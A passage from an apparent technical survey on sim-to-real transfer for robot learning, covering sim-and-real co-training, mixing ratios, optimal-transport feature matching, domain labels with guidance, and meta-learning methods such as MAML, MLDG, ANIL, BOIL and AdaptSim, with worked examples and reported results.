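|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adversarial features | VGG-16 | 27.1 |
| 2017 | *CyCADA*, features only | VGG-16 | 29.2 |
| 2017 | *CyCADA*, image translation | VGG-16 | 34.8 |
| 2018 | Adversarial label maps | VGG-16 | 35.0 |
| 2018 | Adversarial label maps, two levels | ResNet-101 | 42.4 |
| 2021 | ProDA | ResNet-101 | 57.5 |
| 2021 | DAFormer | Transformer | 68.3 |
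| 2022 | HRDA | Transformer | 73.8 |
| 2022 | MIC | Transformer | 75.9 |

In 2018, the same ResNet-101 scored 65.1 when trained on labelled Cityscapes images, 22.7 points higher than with adaptation. By the end of 2022, MIC had passed 65.1 without real labels, but it used a much stronger network and still trailed a transformer trained on real labels.

The table can't separate the effect of the method from that of the network. Scores rose 7.4 points with the move from VGG-16 to ResNet-101 in 2018, but part of that gain came from a second domain classifier. ProDA scored 15 points above the best adversarial method on the same type of network, which is the clearest sign that pseudo-labels helped, although better pretraining also contributed. All the scores were measured on the same 500 labelled images, and using those images to choose settings would inflate the scores.

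## Alignment in robot policies trained on simulated and real demonstrations

Most of the methods so far had no labels for the real data, but robot learning often has a few. When a person steers a real arm through a task, the recording pairs each camera image with the action the person chose, which serves as its label. An engineer with 50 real demonstrations and several thousand simulated ones can train a single policy on both, which makes it less obvious that aligning the simulated and real features still helps.

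### Co-training and the mixing ratio

In co-training, the policy usually learns by behaviour cloning, which means predicting the demonstrator's action from what the robot senses. If $\bar L_{\text{real}}$ and $\bar L_{\text{sim}}$ are the average losses on the two datasets, training minimises

$$L = w\,\bar L_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,\bar L_{\text{sim}}.$$

The mixing ratio $w$ is also the probability that a training example comes from the real data. With 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations of similar length, pooling all the data counts every demonstration equally and gives $w = 50/3050 \approx 0.016$, which researchers call the natural mixing ratio. At $w = 0.5$, each real demonstration counts 60 times as much as each simulated one.

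Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested co-training on three kitchen tasks with a robot arm, using 50 real demonstrations per task, and three tabletop tasks with a humanoid, using 20 per task. Average success on the real robots was 45.3% with real data alone and 83.2% with two kinds of simulated data added. One kind was made for these tasks, with the same goals, similar objects and a roughly matching camera, and the other was a large existing dataset. Adding only the existing dataset gave 76.8%. A good part of the gain came from closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. On the other five tasks, the average rose from 52.4% to 79.8%.

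The simulated demonstrations helped most where the real ones had gaps. Maddukuri and colleagues removed the real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the workspace, then tested the robots on those positions. Co-training raised the arm's success from 11% to 28% and the humanoid's from 43% to 100%.

Success depended heavily on the mixing ratio. On a cup-moving task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best value was $w = 0.01$. (The paper defines the ratio as the simulated share, which is 99% here.) An equal mixture did worse, and lowering $w$ to 0.005 and 0.001 cut success from 95% to as little as 60%.

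Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, studied a single task in more depth, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. With 10 real demonstrations, co-training raised success from 2 of 20 trials to 14. With 50, it raised success from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded in every trial, so co-training could not raise the success rate.

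They repeated the study with a second simulator in place of the real world, which allowed 200 trials per policy. More simulated data improved performance up to a plateau, and only more target data raised that plateau. According to their fitted curves, doubling the simulated data cuts the error of the predicted actions by 18%, and doubling the target data cuts it by 33%.

Adding real data to simulated data does not always help. On one task in *Zero-HLM* (2026), which describes a humanoid that walks and handles objects, a policy trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 real trials, fewer than a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The suggested cause is a remaining visual difference between the two datasets.

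### When identical pictures make a policy worse

Wei and colleagues used their two simulators to test how visual similarity affects co-training, removing one difference between the domains at a time. Identical images improved success when the physics also matched but lowered it when the physics differed. In the second case, giving the policy a label for the domain restored the lost performance.

The sliding block from the start of the report shows why. If the real table is more slippery than the simulated one, the same picture requires a push of 1.98 m/s in simulation and 1.40 m/s in reality, and a policy that can't tell the two tables apart can't choose the right speed. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of four policies that had learned from real data. The classifiers distinguished real from simulated inputs perfectly at the image features and with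 74% to 93% accuracy at the last layer, so the policies had kept information about the domain almost to the output.

If a policy behaves differently in the two domains, it is less clear how simulated data can help. Wei and colleagues compared a deployed policy's actions with the nearest training examples. On the real robot, most of these neighbours were real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. Simulated neighbours appeared mainly in states that the real demonstrations had apparently missed.

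Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, with a robot hand that picks objects off a moving conveyor belt. In one trial, the robot approached an object the way a human operator would and missed it. It then chased the object along the belt with the faster, more direct motion typical of the simulated data. The real data contained few such recoveries because the researchers had thrown out failed attempts.

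Behaviour learned in simulation only transfers if an action has the same effect in the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore separately varied how accurately the simulator reproduced the real system and how closely the simulated motions resembled human ones. An accurate simulator raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and human-like motion raised it by 10, each averaged over the other factor. This ranking is tentative because many of the confidence intervals overlap, but the overall benefit of simulated data is clearer. Adding about 1,500 trajectories from an accurate simulator with human-like motion to 100 real demonstrations raised success from 52% to 86% over 50 trials.

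### Matching examples by optimal transport

In plain co-training, the network has to learn on its own which simulated and real images correspond. Optimal transport can make the correspondence explicit by treating each dataset as a pile of mass and finding how to move one pile onto the other over the least total distance.

Take two simulated and two real images. In each domain, one image shows the gripper 10 cm above a cup and the other shows it closed around the cup. Suppose the network describes each image by one number, and let the cost of moving mass between two images be the squared difference of their features:

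| | Real, above the cup (0.8) | Real, at the cup (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, above the cup (0) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Simulated, at the cup (1) | 0.04 | 0.36 |

A transport plan $\Pi$ lists how much mass goes from each simulated image to each real one. Every image holds half of its domain's mass, so the rows and columns of the plan must each add up to 1/2. That leaves one free number, the mass $t$ that moves between images of the same stage:

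$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} t & \tfrac12 - t \\ \tfrac12 - t & t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{cost} = t\,(0.64 + 0.36) + \left(\tfrac12 - t\right)(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.1 + 0.8t.$$

The plan with the lowest cost has $t = 0$, which matches every image with one from the wrong stage. A network trained to lower this cost would move the features of an image with an open gripper above the cup towards those of an image with a closed gripper. The same failure occurred in the example with reversed labels, where features coincided despite belonging to different classes.

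Now add the gripper's height to the cost. Measured in units of 10 cm, it is 1 above the cup and 0 at the cup, so each mismatched pair costs 1 more. The total becomes

$$t\,(0.64+0.36) + \left(\tfrac12 - t\right)(1.16 + 1.04) = 1.1 - 1.2t,$$

and the cheapest plan is $t = 1/2$, the correct matching. Lowering the cost now moves the real image above the cup from 0.8 towards 0 and the one at the cup from 0.4 towards 1.

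*Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains robot policies on simulated and real demonstrations and matches images across the two domains. The cost of matching two images is the distance between their features plus the distance between the robot's poses when the images were taken. The aim is to give similar features to images that call for similar actions. The cost compares poses instead of actions because a simulated controller and a person steering a real arm can produce the same motion with different action numbers, while the robot's joint angles and gripper position mean the same thing in both domains.

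### Leaving some examples unmatched

Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the mass. That is a problem when the simulator has placed the cup in positions that no real demonstration covers, because those images have no correct partner and the plan will give them a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues use an unbalanced form, which can leave mass behind at a price:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mathbf{p}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^\top\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mathbf{q}).$$

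Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of a pair, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ hold each image's starting mass, and the KL terms grow as the moved mass departs from the starting mass. The full version has one more small term that makes the plan fast to compute. For a single simulated image and a single real one, each with mass 1, the best plan moves a mass of $e^{-c/2\tau}$, where $c$ is the cost of the pair. With $\tau = 0.5$, the plan moves 70% of the mass for a pair with cost 0.36, but only 2% for a pair with cost 4, so the second pair has almost no influence on the network.

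The plan also depends on which images end up in the same training batch. A random batch of 128 images per domain may contain many simulated grasps and few real ones. Cheng and colleagues first compare whole trajectories using dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences by stretching or compressing them in time, then measures the remaining difference. They sample pairs of trajectories with similar pose sequences more often, then fill the batch with moments from those pairs. In an ablation on block stacking, removing this step greatly reduced success at positions that the target demonstrations had not covered. With it, the policy did about as well as one trained on perfectly paired batches.

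They tested the method on a real arm with 10 to 25 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. The new conditions in the table are object positions, shapes or textures that had appeared only in simulation. The numbers are average success rates:

| Input and condition | Real data only | Simulated data only | Co-training | With optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, same as real demonstrations | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
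| Images, new conditions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3D points, same as real demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 3D points, new conditions | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The gains were largest for images under new conditions, where only the simulated data covers those conditions. The success rates for single tasks are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests ten trials each, so a difference on one task means little. In simulated tests, the gains over co-training were smaller. With images, success rose from 0.71 to 0.78 in conditions that the target demonstrations covered and from 0.28 to 0.36 in conditions that they did not cover.

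Cheng and colleagues address only visual differences. They assume that the same pose and scene require the same action in both domains, which is reasonable for slow grasping and placing. The assumption fails for the sliding block, where the arm can need a different push in each domain from the same position behind the block.

### Disjoint, aligned and overlapping features

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of when alignment helps. They study diffusion policies, which start with a random action and remove the noise from it step by step. At each step, the network uses features of the current observation to predict which direction to move the action.

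For the co-training loss, they work out the best possible direction exactly. It is a weighted average of the direction that the real data alone would give and the direction that the simulated data alone would give. The weight on the real direction is

$$\hat w = \frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}}{w\,p_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}},$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ measure how densely the training examples of each kind lie around the current features and the partly denoised action. The features decide these densities, so they decide how much the policy borrows from simulation. With $w = 0.1$ and some invented densities around a real input, the three cases look like this:

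| Features of the two domains | $p_{\text{real}} : p_{\text{sim}}$ | Weight on real data | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1 : 0 | 100% | It ignores the simulated data |
| Structured alignment | 30 : 1 | 77% | It follows real data and borrows from simulated data |
| Overlapping | 1 : 1 | 10% | It can't tell the domains apart and mixes their actions |

In the aligned case, the weight also varies by state. Where the real demonstrations barely cover a state, $p_{\text{real}}$ drops and the simulated data dominate, which fits what Wei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues saw on their robots.

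Overlap is harmless when both domains require the same action. When they require different actions, a diffusion policy with fully overlapping features reproduces both in proportion to their weights. For the sliding block with $w = 0.1$, it would use the simulated speed of 1.98 m/s in about nine pushes out of ten and overshoot on those pushes. A policy that predicts a single action by minimising squared error would output 1.92 m/s, which is wrong for both tables.

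Lei and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with about 30 target points and 3,000 source points on two surfaces, varying the distance between the surfaces. When the surfaces were far apart, the model memorised the target points. When they coincided, its predictions scattered between the two domains. At a moderate distance, it reconstructed the target accurately, including regions with no target points. The distance between the surfaces explained about 50% of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio about 20%.

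### Evidence from manipulation tasks

The main experiments used three tasks: assembling a nut, hanging up a mug, and clearing a mug away. Each had 50 human demonstrations in the target domain and about 3,000 generated ones in the source domain. Lei and colleagues trained policies at many mixing ratios and measured the distance between source and target features with the Wasserstein distance, computed from the optimal transport plan between them. They ran the study with a real robot as the target and also with a second simulator as the target.

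Policies with better-aligned features generally succeeded more often. In most settings the correlation between alignment and success was between 0.6 and 0.8, though one of the two coefficients was sometimes nearer 0.4. When only the physics differed and the objects looked the same, the correlation could be negative, meaning that policies with closer features did worse. On two of the three tasks, policies also did worse in this setting than when both physics and appearance differed.

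The correlation doesn't prove that alignment causes success, because changing the mixing ratio alters both the features and the weight on each dataset. Lei and colleagues tested the cause more directly by adding a domain classifier without gradient reversal, so that training pushed the two domains apart. Average success fell from 0.52 to 0.47, with a drop on each task.

Even in the best policies, the features were far from domain-invariant. A two-layer network could tell real from simulated features with almost 100% accuracy in every setting. This corresponds to a proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance, the measure that motivated domain-adversarial training, of nearly 2, its maximum. The two results are compatible because the measures capture different properties. Suppose every real feature is shifted by 0.1 from its simulated counterpart along one direction in which the features otherwise never vary.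 A classifier can use that direction to separate the two sets perfectly, even though they are close together and have the same shape.

Lei and colleagues then used adversarial training to vary the alignment. With no adversarial loss, the features were easy to tell apart and poorly aligned. A loss weight of 0.05 brought them closer but kept them distinguishable. At 0.5, they were strongly aligned and had lost most of their domain information, and closer alignment was now associated with lower success.

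### Aligning the features and keeping a domain label

A policy can share task features across domains and still distinguish between the domains if it receives the domain information separately. Lei and colleagues align the image features with an adversarial loss in the style of ADDA, and join a domain label to them before the policy uses them. The encoder can then discard differences in appearance, while the policy can still use the label to choose the action that suits the real robot.

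Giving the policy a domain label along with the aligned features avoids the lower bound on the error of domain-invariant features, because that bound assumes the predictor sees only the aligned features. The real demonstrations provide target labels, so the policy can learn from them what should change with the domain. Unsupervised domain adaptation has no target labels, so it can't use a domain label in the same way.

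The label also allows classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training the label is missing from a random 20% of examples, so the network learns to predict a direction $s(c)$ with the label $c$ and another, $s(\varnothing)$, without it. In use, the policy follows

$$\tilde s = (1+\lambda)\,s(c) - \lambda\,s(\varnothing).$$

Suppose the policy predicts 1.0 with the "real" label and 0.6 without it. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses the labelled prediction, 1.0. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it uses 1.2, which exaggerates what is special about the real domain. At $\lambda = -0.5$ it uses 0.8, halfway between the labelled prediction and the unlabelled one, which reflects what the two domains have in common. Wei and colleagues tried zero and positive values and found that the label helped at $\lambda = 0$ but that positive values gave no gain over plain co-training. Lei and colleagues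 also tried negative values, and $-0.5$ worked better.

They compared the methods on a real robot with 30 trials for each task and each of three mixing ratios, 0.016, 0.1 and 0.3. The averages they report take the best mixing ratio for each task, which flatters every method, since some of those best results are luck. The last column averages the same counts over all three ratios:

| Method | Successes out of 30, best ratio per task | Successes out of 30, all ratios |
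|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 8.3 | n/a |
| Co-training | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| With optimal transport | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| With adversarial alignment | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| With domain label | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| With adversarial alignment and domain label | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| The same, with guidance at $\lambda = -0.5$ | 21.0 | 16.3 |

Alignment alone and the label alone did no better than plain co-training, within the noise of the trials. Together they added about three successes out of 30 in the first column and about four in the second. Guidance looks useful in the first column, but over all ratios it added less than one success, so most of the improvement came from combining alignment with the label. (The text of the paper gives a success rate of about 74% for the best method. Its table gives 63 of 90, or 70%.)

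Searching for a mixing ratio on a real robot takes a lot of work, and Lei and colleagues suggest a range to search. For $N$ real and $M$ simulated demonstrations, with $M$ more than five times $N$, the range runs from the natural ratio $N/(N+M)$ to about $\sqrt{N/M}$. With 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, that is 0.016 to 0.13, and at the upper end each real demonstration counts about nine times as much as a simulated one. They advise going higher when the domains differ a lot. The best ratio for the cup task of Maddukuri and colleagues was 0.01, just below the 0.02 at which the range would start for their data, so it makes sense to try a value or two outside the range.

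### Choosing which simulated examples to trust

A mixing ratio weights all simulated demonstrations equally, although some resemble the real task much more than others. *BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026) gives each short stretch of a simulated demonstration its own weight and learns the weights along with the policy. A stretch gets less weight if the policy fits it poorly or if its features are far from those of the nearest real examples. The method has no loss that aligns features.

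They compared it with the alternatives on three tasks with a real arm, using 40 real and 500 simulated demonstrations per task. In the second column of scores, the objects started in places that the real demonstrations did not cover:

| Method | Average score | Average score, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Co-training | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| With MMD | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| With unbalanced optimal transport | 0.62 | 0.36 |
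| Learned weights | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Zhang and colleagues designed the method that performed best in their study, so their comparison of the other methods is more neutral. In that comparison, optimal transport beat plain co-training, which it did not do in the study by Lei and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lei and colleagues left out the step that pairs similar trajectories. Cheng and colleagues had found that step important, and Zhang and colleagues kept it.

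In two simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each method aligned the features. Training with MMD gave the closest match but not the best policy. Learned weights aligned the features much more closely than plain co-training did, reducing the MMD from 0.534 to 0.168 on block stacking without an alignment loss. On the real stacking task, under the strict criterion for success, the policy trained with MMD had a success rate of 0.40 at familiar positions but 0.05 at new ones, where plain co-training reached 0.15.

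## Meta-learning a starting point that adapts in a few steps

Co-training and feature alignment both need data from the target domain during training. That data may not exist yet, or the target may keep changing. For example, a robot that slides objects across tables may work on a dry table one day and a polished one the next. Domain randomisation usually trains one fixed model for many simulated domains. Meta-learning also trains on many simulated domains, but it produces a model that can adapt to a new domain after a few trials.

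### The two loops of MAML

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known method of this kind. MAML trains a model's starting weights so that fine-tuning them on new data by gradient descent works well, whereas ordinary fine-tuning starts from whatever weights earlier training produced.

Let $\theta$ be the starting weights and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the loss on task $i$. When the aim is transfer from simulation, a task can be one simulator with its own friction and masses. The inner loop takes a few examples from the task and moves a copy of the weights one gradient step:

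$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights do on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the losses over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting weights to reduce the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

The outer loop computes the loss at $\theta_i'$ but updates $\theta$. After training, adapting the model to a new task uses only the inner loop.

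Since $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$, the chain rule gives the outer gradient an extra factor:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i') = \left(I - \alpha H_i\right)\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

$H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss at $\theta$. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries. Software never writes it out, because one additional backward pass gives its product with a vector, though that pass takes extra time. With several inner steps, there is one Hessian factor per step, and the computer has to keep the intermediate results of all the steps in memory.

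The first-order shortcut drops the factor in brackets and uses $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$ directly. Finn and colleagues compared the two methods on MiniImageNet, where the network has to sort photographs into five unfamiliar classes. With one labelled example per class, full MAML was 48.70% accurate and the shortcut 48.07%. With five examples per class, the accuracies were 63.11% and 63.15%. The shortcut made the network computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives are close to zero in most places because ReLU networks are nearly linear locally.

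### A start that is worse until it adapts

Suppose two tasks share a single weight $x$, with losses $0.5x^2$ and $1.5(x-4)^2$, and the inner step size is 0.3. The first loss is lowest at $x = 0$ and the second at $x = 4$.

Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses and ends at $x = 3$, where the total is $4.5 + 1.5 = 6.0$. One gradient step on the first task moves $x$ from 3 to 2.1, and one step on the second moves it from 3 to 3.9. The losses after adaptation are 2.205 and 0.015, or 2.22 in total.

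MAML minimises the total after the step. A step on the first task removes 30% of the distance to its optimum, and a step on the second removes 90%, because its loss curves three times as sharply. The total loss after adaptation is therefore

$$0.5\,(0.7x)^2 + 1.5\,\bigl(0.1(x-4)\bigr)^2 = 0.245x^2 + 0.015(x-4)^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.23$. The best start is close to the task that adapts slowly, since one step is nearly enough for the other task from anywhere.

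| Training method | Start | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6.0 | 2.22 |
| MAML, first-order shortcut | 1.2 | 12.5 | 0.47 |
| MAML | 0.23 | 21.3 | 0.23 |

The shortcut stops at 1.2 because it drops the factors 0.7 and 0.1 from the two tasks' gradients, which gives the second task too much weight. The tasks have curvatures of 1 and 3, so second derivatives matter more in this example than they seemed to on MiniImageNet.

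The meta-learned start is good only for tasks like those in training. Suppose the real world is a third task with loss $0.5(x-6)^2$. After one step on it, the jointly trained start has a loss of 2.2 and the MAML start has a loss of 8.2.

Joint training can fail badly when tasks contradict each other. Finn and colleagues trained a network on sine waves with random heights and phases, so the same input had a different correct output on each wave. The jointly trained network learned no useful representation and overfitted when fine-tuned on five points. The MAML network could reconstruct a new wave even when all the fine-tuning points came from one half of the input range.

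### A puck on unknown ice

*Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (Arndt, Hazara and colleagues, 2019) showed the same pattern on a robot. A KUKA arm holding a floorball stick had to hit a hockey puck so that it stopped at a target on a flat, slippery surface. How hard the arm should hit the puck depends on the friction, which the robot isn't given in advance.

Random motor commands would be dangerous on a real arm, so they first trained a generative model on 7,371 safe swings. The model compresses a swing into two numbers, which turned out to correspond roughly to the angle and strength of the shot. The policy receives the target position and chooses these two numbers.

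The policy trained in simulation, with friction along one axis between 0.15 and 0.95, friction along the other within 30% of that, and a puck mass between 50 and 500 g. For each puck, the policy went through three rounds of taking 16 shots and updating its weights from the rewards. The outer loop then improved the policy's performance after those three updates by passing gradients back through all of them. The baseline was a domain-randomised policy trained on the same ranges without adaptation during training.

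Arndt and colleagues tested both policies under four friction conditions in simulation, with 25 repetitions each. The domain-randomised policy was better before adaptation, but the meta-learned policy was consistently better after some adaptation steps. Two of the conditions had friction four times higher along one axis than along the other, well outside the training range, so the result doesn't depend on the test conditions being similar to those in training.

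In two of the four conditions, the baseline got worse as it adapted, in one of them from the first update. Its repeated runs started with identical policies but drifted apart because each learned from its own 16 random shots. Some drifted into regions where the swing model no longer produced sensible swings. The meta-learned policies stayed close together even after ten updates, although training had prepared them for only three. However, both methods used the step size that meta-learning had found for its own policy, and a smaller step might have kept the baseline stable.

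On the real arm, they used a slippery ice hockey puck and an inline hockey puck with higher friction. Each run had four updates of 16 shots, so 64 practice shots in all, and they ran each puck three times. They scored the policy on 16 random targets at every stage, which gives 48 shots per puck and stage. They published the scores as curves without a table, so the size of the gains is hard to state exactly, but the order of the methods was the same as in simulation:

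| | Domain randomisation | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | Better | Worse |
| Ice hockey puck, during adaptation | Improved at first, then got worse | Improved or levelled off |
| Inline hockey puck, during adaptation | No improvement; one run stopped early | Improved or levelled off |

They stopped that run because the policy had moved so far from the safe swings that the arm's movements became unsuitable. They suggest that the ice hockey puck showed early improvement because both policies hit it much too hard at first, so any reduction in strength brought a large reward. Three runs per puck are weak evidence on their own that the baseline is unstable on hardware, but they match the 25 repetitions in simulation.

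Someone who can't afford any practice shots should therefore prefer the randomised policy in this task. Meta-learning pays off after a few dozen shots.

### Holding out a domain in every step

Some deployments allow no adaptation at all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, changed MAML to prepare a model for an unseen domain that it must handle immediately. Their method, meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), splits the training domains into two groups in each step. If $F$ is the average loss on the first group and $G$ the average loss on the held-out group, it minimises

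$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G\bigl(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\bigr).$$

Unlike MAML, which adapts to a task and then tests on the same task, MLDG takes a gradient step on some domains and tests on others. Training therefore favors weights from which a step that helps on some domains also helps on the rest. The split changes at each training step, and the final model needs no data from the new domain.

For a small step size $\alpha$, a first-order expansion shows what the objective adds to ordinary training:

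$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \beta\alpha\; F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

The last term is larger when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose a network has two weights, one for an object's shape and one for its colour, and the gradients are $(1, 2)$ on photographs and $(1, -2)$ on sketches. Their dot product is $1 - 4 = -3$, so a gradient step on the photographs with step size 0.1 raises the loss on sketches by about 0.3. If only the shape weight mattered, both gradients would be $(1, 0)$, and the same step would lower the loss on sketches by about 0.1.

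Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The average accuracy was 67.2% for a network trained on all three styles together and 70.0% for MLDG. On sketches, the style where the plain network did worst, it rose from 53.1% to 59.0%. With $\alpha = 0$, which removes the look-ahead step but keeps everything else, the average was 67.9%, so most of the gain came from the look-ahead. The previous best method scored 69.2%, and a margin of 0.8 points is small for a benchmark with four test domains. (DomainBed, a later benchmark with equal tuning for all methods, found no such advantage over plain training.)

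MLDG was also tested on a control task with varying physics. A cart had to balance a pole for up to 200 time steps, with six combinations of pole length and cart mass in training and three new ones for testing. A policy trained on all six together lasted 144 steps on average, while one trained with MLDG lasted 171. When only the pole length varied, the policy trained on all six lengths lasted 97 steps, with a very large spread between runs, while a policy trained on one randomly chosen length lasted 134 and the MLDG policy lasted 165. Apparently, averaging rewards over very different poles can work worse than training on only one.

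### Does the network adapt, or were its features already good?

A network may score well after a few inner steps because it learned a lot in those steps, or because its features already suited the new task and the inner loop adjusted only the last layer. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish between these explanations.

Raghu et al. (2020) trained a network with MAML on MiniImageNet, then froze some of its layers while it adapted to new classes. When every layer could adapt, accuracy was 46.9% with one example per class and 63.1% with five. When only the last layer could adapt, accuracy was 46.3% and 61.0%. The last layer has to change because its outputs stand for different classes in each task.

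This led to a simpler algorithm, ANIL (almost no inner loop), which adapts only the last layer, both in training and at test time. On average, training steps were 1.7 times faster than with MAML, and adaptation at test time was 4.1 times faster. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImageNet, and did better than MAML on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. On a simulated running robot that had to learn which direction to run, its reward was 363, against 170 for MAML. Removing the last layer at test time and classifying each image by its similarity to the labelled examples gave 48.0% and 62.2% on MiniImageNet.

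So MAML's inner loop does little for most of the network on these benchmarks, but its training procedure still produces better features. With one example per class, classifying by similarity gave 48.4% accuracy with MAML's features and 39.7% with features from ordinary classification training on the same images. Features from a network trained on all the tasks at once, with no adjustment for each task, gave 26.5%, below the 32.9% from a network with random weights.

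The new classes in these tests came from the same collection as the training classes, which makes reuse easy. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, argue that features trained on one domain may not suit another, and that adaptation then has to change them. Their algorithm does the reverse of ANIL. It freezes the last layer in the inner loop and updates everything before it, so the features have to move to the correct side of fixed boundaries. They tested all three algorithms on five-class tasks:

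| Training → test images | Examples per class | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet → MiniImageNet | 1 | 47.4% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars → cars | 5 | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| Cars → birds | 1 | 29.6% | 28.3% | 34.8% |
| Cars → birds | 5 | 32.2% | 38.0% | 45.9% |

BOIL's lead was small on general photographs and much larger when adapting between cars and birds. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL better than the other two algorithms, but report that BOIL still performs best when each algorithm has its best settings. Even the best result on birds is poor, since random guessing is right 20% of the time.

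Another reply is to keep MAML and change the tasks. According to *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021), MAML changes its features substantially when the training tasks require it, so the small changes that Raghu and colleagues saw may reflect benchmarks whose tasks are too alike. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared MAML with ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training won one more comparison than MAML on datasets with little diversity, while MAML won 18 and lost 6 on diverse datasets. The differences were small, and MAML was still harder to train. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) found that accuracy rose with data diversity on twelve image datasets, but diversity explained only 15% to 42% of the variation.

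An engineer can choose how diverse the simulated tasks are. Whether the early layers need to adapt probably depends on the kind of gap between simulation and reality. In the puck task, the target position means the same thing on every surface and only the correct shot changes, so adjusting the last layer might well be enough. A model is more likely to need new features when it sees camera images of an unfamiliar material.

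### Learning how to adjust the simulator

The two loops can also act on the simulator. Here the inner problem is to train a policy in a simulator with given settings, and the outer problem is to choose settings that produce a good policy for the real world. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, write this as

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} \; R(\pi_{\mathcal{E}}^*;\, E_{\text{real}}), \qquad \pi_{\mathcal{E}}^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\, R(\pi; E),$$

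where $\mathcal{E}$ is a distribution over simulator settings, such as friction and object shape, and $R$ is the reward for the task. Unlike system identification, this objective ignores how well the simulated motion matches the real one and counts only the result of the task.

Solving the outer problem by trial and error would take many real trials, so AdaptSim learns to solve it in simulation. In the first phase, it picks a random simulated environment to stand in for the real one, trains a task policy under some initial simulator settings, and runs that policy in the chosen environment. Based on the resulting motion, a second policy, called the adaptation policy, keeps each setting or moves it up or down by a fixed step of 10% to 15% of its range. The task policy is then retrained under the new settings. The adaptation policy is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when the retrained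 task policy does well. In the second phase, the same adaptation policy uses motion from the real robot.

Ren and colleagues compared this with system identification on a simulated double pendulum, where at least one of the target's true settings lay outside the range available to the simulator. The table gives the mismatch between simulated and target motion, and a score that is 1 for the best possible settings within the range:

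| Target | Mismatch, AdaptSim | Mismatch, system identification | Score, AdaptSim | Score, system identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 11.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 16.4 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

System identification matched the motion better every time but always produced a worse policy. When no simulator settings can reproduce the target, settings that match it more closely on average can be wrong about the part that matters for the task. This result complements the pendulum study by Rizvi and Tomar, where measurement did much better but the simulator's equations were exactly right.

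The same thing happened with a real arm that scooped up food with a spatula. A slice of cucumber is a thin cylinder, and system identification correctly inferred a cylinder, but the resulting policy failed completely. AdaptSim inferred an ellipsoid, and its policy lifted the spatula later and succeeded 60% of the time. These results are averages over only five trials.

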